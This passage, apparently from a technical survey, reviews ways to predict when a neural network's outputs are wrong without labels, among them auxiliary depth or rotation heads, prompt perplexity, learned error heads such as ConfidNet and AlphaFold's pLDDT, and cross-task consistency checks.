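A sensor can also supply the right answer. Many experimental self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, Klingner, Bär and colleagues (2021) used LiDAR to judge a network that labels every pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on. An auxiliary head used the same image to estimate the distance at each pixel, and they checked those estimates against the LiDAR readings.

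The auxiliary score was the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the LiDAR reading. The main score was the usual one for segmentation. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, then averages over classes. Klingner and colleagues damaged the images at 12 strengths, using two kinds of random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack (small changes computed to mislead the network). They fitted a quadratic curve from the depth score to the segmentation score on 50 images and tested it on 150 others. Each data point was one image at one level of damage, so the method could in principle estimate the segmentation score for a single image.

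They also varied how much of the network the two tasks shared. The backbone is an encoder that turns the image into features, and each task has a decoder that turns those features into a full-size map. The first few layers of the two decoders have the same design, so the tasks can share those too.

| Shared parts | Correlation of the two scores | Average error of the estimate (points) | Segmentation score on clean images |
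|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 7.55 | 35.0 |
| Encoder | 0.84 | 5.33 | 39.4 |
| Encoder and 1 decoder layer | 0.82 | 5.87 | 40.8 |
| Encoder and 2 decoder layers | 0.82 | 5.67 | 38.7 |
| Encoder and 3 decoder layers | 0.83 | 4.96 | 35.8 |
| Encoder and 4 decoder layers | 0.88 | 4.07 | 33.9 |

Sharing the encoder improved both the indicator and the segmentation. Sharing one or two more layers didn't help the indicator. Sharing four more raised the correlation to 0.88, but the segmentation score was 5.5 points lower than with only the encoder shared, perhaps because too few layers remained for each task to specialise. The estimation error also shrank, but part of that may come from the weaker segmentation, whose score has less room to fall when the images get worse. Klingner and colleagues recommended sharing only the encoder.

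Even two entirely separate networks had a correlation of 0.67. They shared no features, so the correlation must come from the images, because heavy noise degrades any network's predictions. Sharing features accounts only for the rise from 0.67 to 0.84.

The order of training mattered about as much as the layers. Training both tasks together from the start gave a correlation of 0.77 and an average error of 6.01 points. Training segmentation first, and then the depth decoder with the encoder frozen, raised the correlation to 0.86 and lowered the error to 4.45. A final round of joint training raised the segmentation score from 35.0 to 39.4 but increased the error to 5.33 (the "Encoder" row in the table). All three orders that began with depth gave correlations of only 0.77 or 0.78.

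The frozen version deserves more attention than Klingner and colleagues gave it. Training a second decoder on a frozen encoder doesn't change the main output, so the segmentation score stayed at 35.0, the same as for the segmentation network alone. Klingner and colleagues counted this score as a drawback because joint training did better. But someone with a finished network could add a depth head this way without retesting the main output, and would get a better indicator than joint training gave.

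Most importantly, the depth and segmentation scores were hardly correlated on undamaged images. Klingner and colleagues concluded that their method relies only on both tasks getting worse as the damage increases, not on any intrinsic link between them. A poor depth score on an undamaged image is therefore little reason to doubt its segmentation. The correlation of 0.84 comes from pooling many levels of damage. They also tested the regression only on four kinds of damage that were already in the data used to fit it, and none of these was rain, glare or darkness.

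An indicator that tracks damage should improve when averaged over several images with the same damage, because the differences between individual scenes cancel out. Averaging over three frames cut the error from 5.33 to 3.88 points, 11 frames cut it to 3.02, and 101 frames only to 2.68. Averaging also delays the estimate. With frames ten seconds apart, the estimate for the middle of an 11-frame window arrives 50 seconds late, which is acceptable for nightfall but not for entering a tunnel.

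Klingner and colleagues had no labelled videos, so they averaged over images drawn at random from the test set. In simulated drives, frames 10 to 20 seconds apart differed about as much as random images when the surroundings changed quickly. They differed less on a monotonous highway or when the car barely moved. In those conditions, averaging would probably help less than it did with random images.

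### Newer ways to estimate accuracy without labels

Later researchers first looked for a better auxiliary task. *CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses a contrastive task. The system makes two altered versions of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours, and the auxiliary head has to pick out the matching version from a batch of others. The right answer is known without human labelling because the system made both versions. The estimate missed by 0.49 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.24 on USPS, compared with 3.74 and 12.42 for rotation.

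These figures come from different classifiers, however. The *CAME* classifier had a true accuracy of 80.8% on CIFAR-10.1 and 88.6% on USPS, while the one that Deng, Gould and Zheng tested had 88.2% and 65.5%. The error of 0.49 was also the best result from four settings of the weight on the contrastive loss. The other three gave errors from 0.71 to 2.87, and an engineer without labels cannot tell which setting is best.

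*CAME* gives another example of why each network needs its own line. A version that learned the contrastive task first and classification afterwards was right on 94.9% of the matching questions but only 61.2% of the classifications. The version that learned both together scored 88.5% and 80.8%. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) compared models on CIFAR-10 and found that a lower contrastive loss didn't imply better classification. Rotation accuracy was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.905, but it was a poor guide among the less accurate models.

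The older distance method is a fairer comparison for rotation, because the classifiers used with each had similar true accuracies on the digit sets. *CAME* collects results in which the best version of the distance method estimated accuracy more closely than rotation on four of the six real test sets in the table above. On USPS, its estimate was off by 0.03 points.

Most of the newer methods have no auxiliary task. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that use only a trained classifier's outputs. It left out self-supervised and agreement methods, many of which need several models or a change of architecture. The best score on average was the nuclear norm, which measures how confident the predictions are and how evenly they spread over the classes. To compute it, one stacks the predicted probabilities into a matrix with one row per photograph,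 adds up the matrix's singular values, and divides by the largest possible total. With ten classes, the score is 1 if the classifier is always certain and uses all classes equally, 0.32 if it is always certain but always picks the same class, and 0.1 if it always gives every class the same probability.

Over four groups of test sets, a linear fit on the nuclear norm explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 86.3% for a fit on average confidence. On CIFAR-10 alone, the nuclear norm explained 99.2% and average confidence 89.1%. The 95% for rotation lies between those two CIFAR-10 figures, but such comparisons across papers are loose. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested the same two scores on CIFAR-10 with the same three network designs and found the opposite order, with 93.5% for the nuclear norm and 95.4% for average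 confidence. Neither paper ran rotation on its own classifiers, so it is still unknown whether a rotation head would add anything to the nuclear norm.

The output scores are the obvious starting point for a finished classifier because they need no retraining. But they can be unreliable when some classes are much rarer than others, a problem that a measured auxiliary error may avoid. The nuclear norm is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, and it became unreliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many photographs as the most common one. The imbalance would be far greater in a clinic where nearly all moles are harmless. Average confidence held up much better in the same test.

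*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* objects more broadly that the usual methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions may be biased on new data. A rotation label or a LiDAR reading comes from outside the model, so an auxiliary head that is confidently wrong gets a bad score. Converting that score to main-task accuracy can still give the wrong answer, because the conversion assumes that new conditions affect the two heads in the same proportion as the degraded copies did.

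All these results are for images. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* also tested its scores on a text task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best of them accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy and the worst for 46%, while on images every score averaged at least 73%.

### A language model's loss on its prompt

A language model has a free label of its own. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and while nobody knows the right tokens for the answer, the prompt is already there. A program can check how well the model predicts each token of the prompt from the ones before it. This doesn't even take an auxiliary head, because the main head makes these predictions anyway. The usual score is perplexity:

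perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time.

Lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy across some groups of questions. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), one prompt template had perplexities of 24.6, 19.8, 16.4 and 13.7 on four datasets, and the model's accuracies on them were 57%, 62%, 68% and 73%. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024) found the same tendency across question-answering datasets, with some outliers. A few datasets can differ in many ways at once, so this is weak evidence that perplexity itself is informative.

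*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) held the task fixed and varied the wording, testing about a hundred or more prompts per task. When a model with 175 billion parameters sorted news articles by topic, perplexity had a correlation of −0.77 with accuracy, so more familiar wordings tended to work better. For film reviews and offensive tweets, the correlation was slightly positive. Choosing prompts with low perplexity still raised this model's accuracy by 1.8 points on average. This helps with writing prompts, but each perplexity was averaged over 1,000 examples, so it can't show which answers are wrong.

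In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's perplexity on a single question, a measure of prompt loss, predicts that it will answer that question wrongly. For a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.618 on trivia, 0.577 on science questions and 0.536 on school mathematics problems. They also asked the model whether it could answer each question and used the probability of "yes" as a score, which gave AUROCs of 0.649, 0.613 and 0.533 on the same three subjects. Perplexity was therefore a weak indicator on trivia and barely better than chance on mathematics, and asking the model worked slightly better on trivia and science.

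A likely reason is that perplexity measures how unusual a question's wording is, which has little to do with how hard it is to answer. "What did I have for breakfast today?" is predictably worded, but the model can't know the answer. A question full of spelling mistakes has high perplexity but may be easy to answer. As with the depth head, a rise in average prompt loss could still be a useful sign that users have started sending a different kind of text.

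Prompt loss works better as a training objective. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted models to specialised subjects by training them on the questions alone, and reported gains of at least 20% on their benchmark of specialised knowledge. They also checked the condition behind the test-time training theorem, that the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. The inner product of the question and answer gradients was non-negative in 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs.

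This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' poor AUROCs, because aligned gradients don't imply that the errors coincide. Even after such training, a lower loss doesn't prove that the model has learned the facts. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that a model can improve its loss on a text and still fail to produce the new facts when asked.

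## Training a head to predict the main output's error

Rotation accuracy and prompt loss are useful error indicators only if the model also fails at the checkable task when its main output is wrong. A learned error head needs no second task because engineers train it directly on the main output's mistakes.

The clinic could train an error head for its skin-lesion classifier. Its engineers would run the classifier on labelled pictures and compare each answer with the label to get the error head's target. The target can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the size of the classifier's loss. If the main output is an outline of the mole, the target can be a quality score, such as how well the outline overlaps a doctor's. The engineers would then attach a few layers to the backbone's features and train them to predict the target. Cross-entropy (the rotation head's negative-logarithm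 loss) suits a right-or-wrong target, and squared error suits a quantity. A ranking loss is enough if the clinic only wants the worst answers to come first.

Finally, the engineers must decide whether to let this training change the backbone. If the backbone changes, the main output changes too, and the classifier's mistakes no longer exactly match the ones the engineers recorded.

### Predicting the loss or the true class's probability

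*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) adds a small module that predicts the main head's loss on each image. Yoo and Kweon used these predictions to choose which unlabelled images people should label next, expecting the images with the highest loss to be the most useful. In their 18-layer classifier, the module takes features from four depths of the backbone, reduces each set to 128 numbers, and combines them into one score. A deeper or wider module did about as well.

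Training the module with squared error failed. The main loss shrinks as the classifier learns, so the module mostly followed the overall scale of the loss instead of telling images apart. Yoo and Kweon therefore compared images in pairs. If two images have real losses a and b and predicted losses â and b̂, the pair adds this amount to the module's training loss:

max(0, 1 − s(â − b̂)), where s is 1 if a > b and −1 otherwise.

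Suppose two pictures have real losses of 2.0 and 0.5. Predictions of 1.5 and 0.3 give a ranking loss of zero, because they are in the right order and more than 1 apart. Predictions of 0.8 and 0.3 are also in the right order but too close together, so they give a ranking loss of 0.5. Halving both real losses changes neither result, so the shrinking scale is no longer a problem. But the predictions also have no fixed units. They can rank a clinic's pictures, but their average doesn't estimate the classifier's accuracy.

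On test images, the module correctly ranked 90.7% of image pairs by loss for classification, about 75% for locating body joints, and about 70% for object detection. Guessing would give 50%. For body joints, the predicted loss correlated with the real loss at 0.68, compared with 0.45 for the entropy of the network's output. For classification, where entropy was already a good guide, labelling the images the module selected gave a final accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 90.6% for entropy and 87.6% for random selection.

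In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) designed a target specifically for classifiers, the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph of a cat a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog", and gives another cat photograph 0.35 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog". Its top probability is 0.55 both times, though only the first answer is right. The true-class probability differs, at 0.55 for the first photograph and 0.35 for the second. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a right answer and one below 1/K guarantees a wrong one. Between those limits, the answer could be right or wrong.

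Nobody knows the true class of a new photograph, so Corbière and colleagues trained a head, ConfidNet, to predict its probability. ConfidNet has five layers on top of the classifier's last features. Its training loss over N photographs is

L = (1/N) Σ [ĉ(x) − P(y | x)]²

where ĉ(x) is the head's prediction for photograph x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class y. The usual classification loss is −log P(y | x), so for a classifier, ConfidNet and Yoo and Kweon's module predict the same thing on different scales. Squared error works for ConfidNet because the classifier is already finished and frozen, so the targets don't move.

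The next table compares ConfidNet with the classifier's top probability. Average precision is the share of alarms that are real errors, averaged over thresholds that catch anywhere from a few errors to all of them.

| Task | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, ConfidNet | Average precision, top probability | Average precision, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
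| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.459 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| CamVid street scenes | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 |

ConfidNet did better in every row, but its AUROC was never more than 0.007 higher. The improvement in average precision was large only on the handwritten digits, where errors are very rare.

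A right-or-wrong target gave an average precision of 0.480 on CIFAR-10, below the 0.499 for the true-class probability. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the true-class probability carries more information when errors are scarce. A right-or-wrong target treats a correct answer with a probability of 0.6, which was nearly a mistake, the same as one with 0.99. More layers don't seem to help, as *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), which develops the method further, found that extra depth left performance unchanged.

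### Which mistakes to train on

A classifier makes too few mistakes on its own training data to train an error head well. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier was wrong on 4.4% of its training photographs but on 34% of photographs kept out of training. The training mistakes are also unrepresentative, because the network has adjusted its weights to fit the training photographs, including many that it would have got wrong had they been new. An error head trained on the same photographs can learn to predict no error on others like them.

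ConfidNet did worse in five of six tests when Corbière and colleagues trained it on a held-out 10% of the data, even though held-out mistakes should be better for training. For the simple digit network, average precision fell from 0.573 to 0.334. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on held-out data, so the 6,000 held-out digits contained fewer than 180 mistakes to learn from. The exception was CIFAR-100, where average precision rose from 0.737 to 0.739. That difference is too small to mean much by itself, but ConfidNet was trained on about a ninth as many photographs.

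An error head needs held-out data with plenty of mistakes in it. Setting aside more data would provide more mistakes but leave less data for training the classifier. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off. An engineer splits the data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers that each leave out a different part, and records each classifier's mistakes on the part it left out. Every labelled picture then provides a held-out result. However, this requires ten extra training runs, and the results come from classifiers slightly different from the one in use.

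### What the error head's training may change

Freezing the main network keeps its output unchanged. Corbière and colleagues froze the classifier, trained ConfidNet on its features, and then fine-tuned a separate copy of the backbone for ConfidNet. Fine-tuning the copy raised average precision from 0.727 to 0.737 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.439 to 0.459 on the convolutional digit network. But a second backbone must then run on every input, which removes the computational savings that make auxiliary heads attractive.

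Yoo and Kweon trained the classifier and the module together, then stopped the module's gradient from reaching the backbone after 120 of the 200 passes through the data. Joint training lets the backbone learn features useful for predicting errors, but it also changes the main model, which then needs testing again. If the main model is already finished, freezing it is the better default. ConfidNet loses little accuracy this way, and Klingner and colleagues' depth head gave a better indicator when they trained it on a frozen encoder.

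Joint training can also make the main output worse, because the error head's target depends on that output. Suppose the target is the main prediction's squared error, which is 0.04, and the error head predicts 0.09. Training can close this gap by lowering the head's prediction or by making the main prediction worse. Engineers prevent the second with a stop-gradient, which treats the main prediction as a constant when computing the gradient of the error head's loss.

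### Learning from a deeper search in Go

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, uses a stop-gradient in this way. Its network looks at a position and estimates who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations, called playouts, and averages the network's estimates of the positions they reach. The search is usually more accurate than the network's first impression, so the program can use it as the right answer when training an error head. The head's target at turn t is

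(v − z)², where z = (1 − λ) [S(t) + λS(t+1) + λ²S(t+2) + …].

Here v is the network's estimate at turn t, and S(t) is the search's value at that turn. On a full-sized board λ is about 5/6, so the current turn has weight 1/6 and each later turn has 5/6 the weight of the one before. A second error head does the same for the predicted score of the game. Both heads train with the Huber loss, which acts like squared error for small errors but grows more slowly for large ones, so that a few extreme positions don't dominate the loss.

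KataGo plays its own training games, so it can produce as many new positions and mistakes as training requires without human labels. But the head learns only about mistakes that the search corrects within the next several turns. If the search misses the same tactic as the network, the target shows no error.

During play, KataGo gives less weight to playouts with a high predicted error, so an estimate made in the middle of a fight counts for less than one made in a calm position. KataGo's documentation doesn't report how closely predicted error correlates with real error. KataGo's developers inspected positions by hand and found that the predicted error was low in calm positions, rose when fights broke out, and fell once the fights were resolved.

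The version that introduced this weighting in 2021 was about 75 Elo points stronger than the one before, or about 50 if the older version's search was well tuned. A 50-point lead means an expected score of 57% against the weaker program. The same release changed how the search balances new moves against promising ones. The developers measured the two changes only together, so the error head's own contribution is unknown.

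KataGo later also used the error head to train a second set of move suggestions. This training gives more weight to positions that turned out unexpectedly well for the player to move. To measure surprise, KataGo divides the improvement over the predicted value by the square root of the predicted squared error. The same improvement therefore counts as more surprising in a calm position, where the predicted error is smaller, than in a fight. Using these suggestions in the search added about 40 to 90 Elo.

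### Scoring the parts of a protein structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, also called residues. One part of a predicted shape can be accurate while another is badly wrong, so a single score for the whole protein isn't enough. A small network therefore takes each residue's final features and predicts that residue's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, a score called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test).

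The real test compares the distances between a residue and its neighbours in the predicted structure with the same distances in the true one. Each distance gets a quarter of a point for each limit its error is within: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). A distance that is off by 1.5 ångströms is within two of the limits, so it gets half a point. The score is the average over all the neighbours.

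The head predicts a probability for each of many ranges of this score. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* gives the training loss for a newer version with 50 ranges and a separate score for each atom:

L = −(1/N) Σ Σ y log p

The sums run over the N atoms and the 50 ranges. For each atom and range, y is 1 if the range contains the atom's real score and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability that it does.

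A predicted protein structure can have high local scores even when its parts are in the wrong places relative to each other. For example, two rigid parts joined by a flexible link can each be accurate while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold covers this case with its predicted aligned error (PAE), an estimate of how far one residue would be out of place if the predicted and true structures were lined up on another. The PAE head is a single linear layer on the network's features for each pair of residues. EMBL-EBI's *PAE a measure of global confidence in AlphaFold predictions* explains how to read the results as a square plot, where dark green means low error. The diagonal is always dark green because it compares each residue with itself.

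AlphaFold's developers added the predicted aligned error (PAE) head to a model that already worked. According to AlphaFold's instructions, as hosted by Galaxy, they fine-tuned five models to output PAE, in addition to the five they had used in the CASP14 structure-prediction competition. The predicted pairwise errors also yield pTM, an estimate of the whole structure's accuracy.

Jumper and colleagues tested the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were all newer than the training data. The correlation with real accuracy was 0.76 for pLDDT and 0.85 for pTM. The best-fitting line for pLDDT was

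real score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so a chain with a pLDDT of 90 had a real score of about 88.6 on average. Scores this close to the truth can be used almost directly, unlike the unitless ones from Yoo and Kweon's module. But each data point was a whole chain, so the correlation shows that the score separates well-predicted proteins from badly predicted ones. It says less about how well the score finds the bad residues within a single protein.

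*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to several molecules together. AlphaFold 3 gives confidence scores for atoms, pairs of residues and the interfaces between molecules (*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*). An interface score matters to someone studying how a drug binds, because the predicted shapes of both molecules can be accurate even when their relative position is wrong.

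### Choosing among outlines of an object

*Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to in an image. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so the model can return several outlines, called masks. An error head predicts how well each mask overlaps the true one, so that a program can choose between them. The overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the same ratio that Klingner and colleagues used to score segmentation. In Meta's released code for the next version, SAM 2, this head has three layers by default, with 256 units in each hidden layer.

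Since all the masks come from the same image, an error head that takes only the image's features can't distinguish good masks from bad ones. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) solves this by giving its error head both the predicted mask and the features of that image region. *SegmentAnyTreeV2* (2026), which outlines individual trees in three-dimensional scans of forests, has a separate list of features for each candidate tree. It computes the mask and its predicted quality from that list, then ranks the candidates by predicted quality.

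Choosing by predicted IoU is still worse than choosing by real IoU. *SAMRefiner* (2025), which uses SAM to improve rough masks, found such a gap and attributed it to the error head not being trained for the particular objects. It retrains the head without true masks, using a ranking loss that teaches the head to give the highest score to the candidate most similar to the rough mask. The training changes only a small set of added weights inside the error head, so SAM still produces the same masks. However, the most similar candidate may not be the best one, because a better mask can differ from the rough mask where it corrects errors.

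*SAM 3* (2025) takes the name of a concept and outlines every object that matches it. Because the image may contain no such object, the model has a separate presence score for whether the concept appears at all, and multiplies each candidate's own score by it. If the presence score for "bus" is 0.1, a candidate with a score of 0.9 ends up with 0.09. Training worked best when the candidates' scores were learned only from images that contained the concept. Researchers are still working on how to choose the right candidate, and *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) applies a new selection method, HYDRA, to the masks that SAM 3 produces for a single prompt.

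### Is a classifier's own confidence enough?

A classifier's answer comes with a probability of being right, unlike predicted protein coordinates or object outlines. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right given its last-layer features, the chance of an error would be one minus the top probability, and no error head using the same features could rank the answers better. So an error head can improve on the top probability only by correcting flaws in those probabilities or by using information that the last-layer features no longer contain.

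*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared ConfidNet and two other learned scores with scores computed from the classifier's ordinary outputs. The tests used six image collections and included ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes.

To score each method, they sorted the answers by confidence, measured the error rate among the most confident ones, and averaged this rate over every possible cut-off. Suppose a classifier gets one of four photographs wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. This average, called AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), is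 also lower when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

The table below gives results on ordinary test images, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better. The middle column is for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the classifier's probabilities over 50 runs, each with a random part of the network switched off.

| Images | Top probability | Top probability, 50 runs | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
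| BREEDS (objects and animals) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet did better than the plain top probability on three collections and worse on three, including the wildlife photographs, where its score was more than twice as high (lower is better). It beat the 50-run average only on the tissue slides. In six more tests with corrupted images or unfamiliar subtypes, ConfidNet beat the plain top probability twice and the 50-run average once.

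Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no existing method beat the classifier's own probabilities across a realistic range of conditions. The table supports this conclusion, but the strongest version of that baseline often needs 50 runs per image. With a single run, ConfidNet and the top probability scored similarly on every dataset except the wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They tested the learned scores only on convolutional networks, although they included vision transformers in other comparisons.

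Which method does better also depends on the metric. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the 50-run average, as Corbière and colleagues had reported, but the 50-run average had a better AURC because dropout made the classifier more accurate. AURC is the right measure for choosing a whole system, but someone monitoring a finished classifier can't change its accuracy, so how well each score ranks that classifier's mistakes matters more.

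Deep Gamblers, another learned method, gives the classifier an extra output for withholding an answer. This output was usually a worse error score than the ordinary top probability. But training with it seemed to improve the classifier's ordinary probabilities, and their average over 50 runs was the best error score for convolutional networks on ordinary test images in three of the six collections.

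Rounding can make the baseline, the model's top probability, look worse than it is. 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities just below 1 to exactly 1, so answers with slightly different confidences tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the top probability was 0.859 in 32-bit precision and 0.949 in 64-bit. This difference is more than ten times as large as any AUROC gain in ConfidNet's original results. Engineers should therefore compute the top probability in 64-bit precision before deciding that an error head is better.

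An error predictor doesn't have to use the backbone's features. Adding them brought no clear gain in Advani, Hogale and Kumar's driving tests. An engineer can therefore start with a small predictor that takes only the main output and other readily available signals, and add the backbone's features only if they improve its results on held-out mistakes.

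## Comparing outputs that should agree

Unlike a learned error head, a comparison of two outputs needs only a rule for when they conflict. If an object detector finds a ball in part of a photograph and a depth network finds a flat surface there, at least one of them is probably wrong, though both could be right if the ball is on a poster. But outputs often come in different units, so a program can't directly subtract one from the other. In *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, which uses the ball example, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) train networks to convert one kind of output into another so that a program can measure the difference.

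### Turning a conflict into a number

A network can predict surface normals, the direction each surface faces, directly from a photograph. Or one network can predict depth and a second can convert the depth map into normals. Zamir and colleagues call these two routes inference paths. Both produce normals, so their results should agree. The second network learns the conversion from examples, so comparing paths also works for tasks with no known formula linking them, as long as the tasks are statistically related.

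Let f_D and f_N be the networks that predict depth and normals from a photograph x, g the conversion from depth to normals, and D and N the right answers. The triangle constraint adds a conflict term to the two ordinary errors:

|f_D(x) − D| + |g(f_D(x)) − f_N(x)| + |f_N(x) − N|

Because the conversion is imperfect, the middle term would penalise even two perfect predictions. Zamir and colleagues therefore trained the depth network with a different loss:

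|f_D(x) − D| + |g(f_D(x)) − g(D)|

This is zero whenever the depth is exactly right, even if the conversion is poor. It also compares predictions only with correct answers, so two networks can't reduce it by agreeing on the same mistake.

On a new photograph, consistency energy measures how much the paths conflict, without needing the right answers. For task k out of n tasks, it is

E_k(x) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ (|g_ik(f_i(x)) − f_k(x)| − μ_i) / σ_i

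The sum runs over the other tasks i, and g_ik converts task i's output into task k's. μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the difference for that path. Subtracting the mean removes the conflict that an imperfect conversion usually causes.

Suppose normals computed from depth usually differ from the direct prediction by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If they differ by 0.20 on one photograph, that path contributes (0.20 − 0.10)/0.05 = 2. If a second path, through shading, differs by its usual amount, it contributes 0, and the energy is the average of the two, 1. The separate terms also help locate the error, because a wrong depth map affects only the depth term, while a wrong direct prediction affects every term.

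Zamir and colleagues trained their networks on a dataset of about four million indoor images. On test images from the same dataset, consistency energy had a correlation of 0.67 with the true error, so a linear fit accounts for about 45% of the variation in error. Some of that correlation may come from pooling bare rooms with cluttered ones. Klingner and colleagues' depth and segmentation scores, by contrast, were hardly correlated on undamaged images.

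Consistency energy also distinguished the indoor images from outdoor driving scenes and images from the video game Doom, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for an existing method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These scores don't measure how well the energy finds wrong predictions.

Zamir and colleagues used a separate network for each prediction and each conversion, so these results are not direct evidence for auxiliary heads. They found that the errors of different paths were uncorrelated enough to make combining the paths look promising. Heads that share a backbone would probably make more correlated errors.

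One network, trained for comparison, had a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each task. Its outputs were much less consistent than those of the networks trained for consistency, so a shared encoder doesn't make predictions consistent by itself. An error indicator can use the remaining disagreements, but some may be routine conflicts that have little to do with whether a particular image is difficult.

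### Combining uncertainty from several tasks

The failure detector in *See Yourself in Others* predicts the error of one chosen task by combining every task's map of its own uncertainty. A small network assigns a weight to each task at each pixel, and the weighted sum is the predicted error. The detector is a form of learned error head, since its training requires the true errors. It has no fixed rule for what counts as a conflict, but the weighting network receives the photograph and all the tasks' predictions, so it can learn which combinations of predictions tend to go with mistakes.

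The table shows how well the detector found segmentation errors in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The correlation is the pixel-by-pixel measure Pomerleau used for reconstructed images, applied here to the maps of predicted and true error. The last column gives the share of correctly labelled pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

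| Tasks used | Correlation with true error | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.494 | 57.0% |
| Segmentation and depth | 0.609 | 27.8% |
| Segmentation, depth and surface normals | 0.649 | 28.0% |

Adding depth halved the false alarms. Adding surface normals raised the correlation further but didn't reduce the false alarms at this threshold. A fourth task, separating individual objects of the same class, lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.641.

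Here too, each task had its own separately published network. The results support using several tasks, but they don't show that the tasks should share a backbone.

The starting point of 0.494 also makes the improvement look larger than it is. The entropy of the segmentation network's own probabilities, which requires no extra training, had a correlation of 0.572. When the detector used this entropy as its measure of segmentation uncertainty, the three-task version reached 0.681. That is a gain of 0.109 over entropy alone, compared with the 0.155 in the table.

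Even that gain depended on a separate weight for every pixel. With one weight per 16-by-16-pixel block, the correlation was 0.568, no better than entropy alone. On night-time images from another collection, entropy alone had a higher correlation than the full detector (0.578 against 0.544), but the detector had higher average precision (0.867 against 0.830).

### When one model contradicts itself

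In some vision-language models, tasks share far more than an encoder, and a single model writes captions, answers questions, locates objects and generates images. Maharana, Kamath and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* that such models still give contradictory outputs across tasks. One model preferred a caption about a cat eating a rabbit, but answered "bird" when asked what the cat was eating.

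One test of consistency uses 1,500 examples with known captions and answers, and changes one detail in each, such as "keyboard" to "laptop". A model counts as consistent if it gives a higher probability to the original version in both captioning and question answering, or to the altered version in both. A model can therefore be consistent but wrong, for example if it prefers "laptop" in both tasks when the correct word is "keyboard".

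Maharana and colleagues simulated how consistency depends on where the errors fall. It was generally high when the model made the same errors on both tasks, low when it made different ones, and fairly close to 50% when the errors were independent. Suppose a model is right on 80% of examples in each task:

- If the errors are identical, consistency is 100%, and disagreement catches none of them.
- If the errors are independent, the model is right on both tasks 64% of the time and wrong on both 4% of the time, so consistency is 68%. Disagreement catches 80% of the errors in either task.
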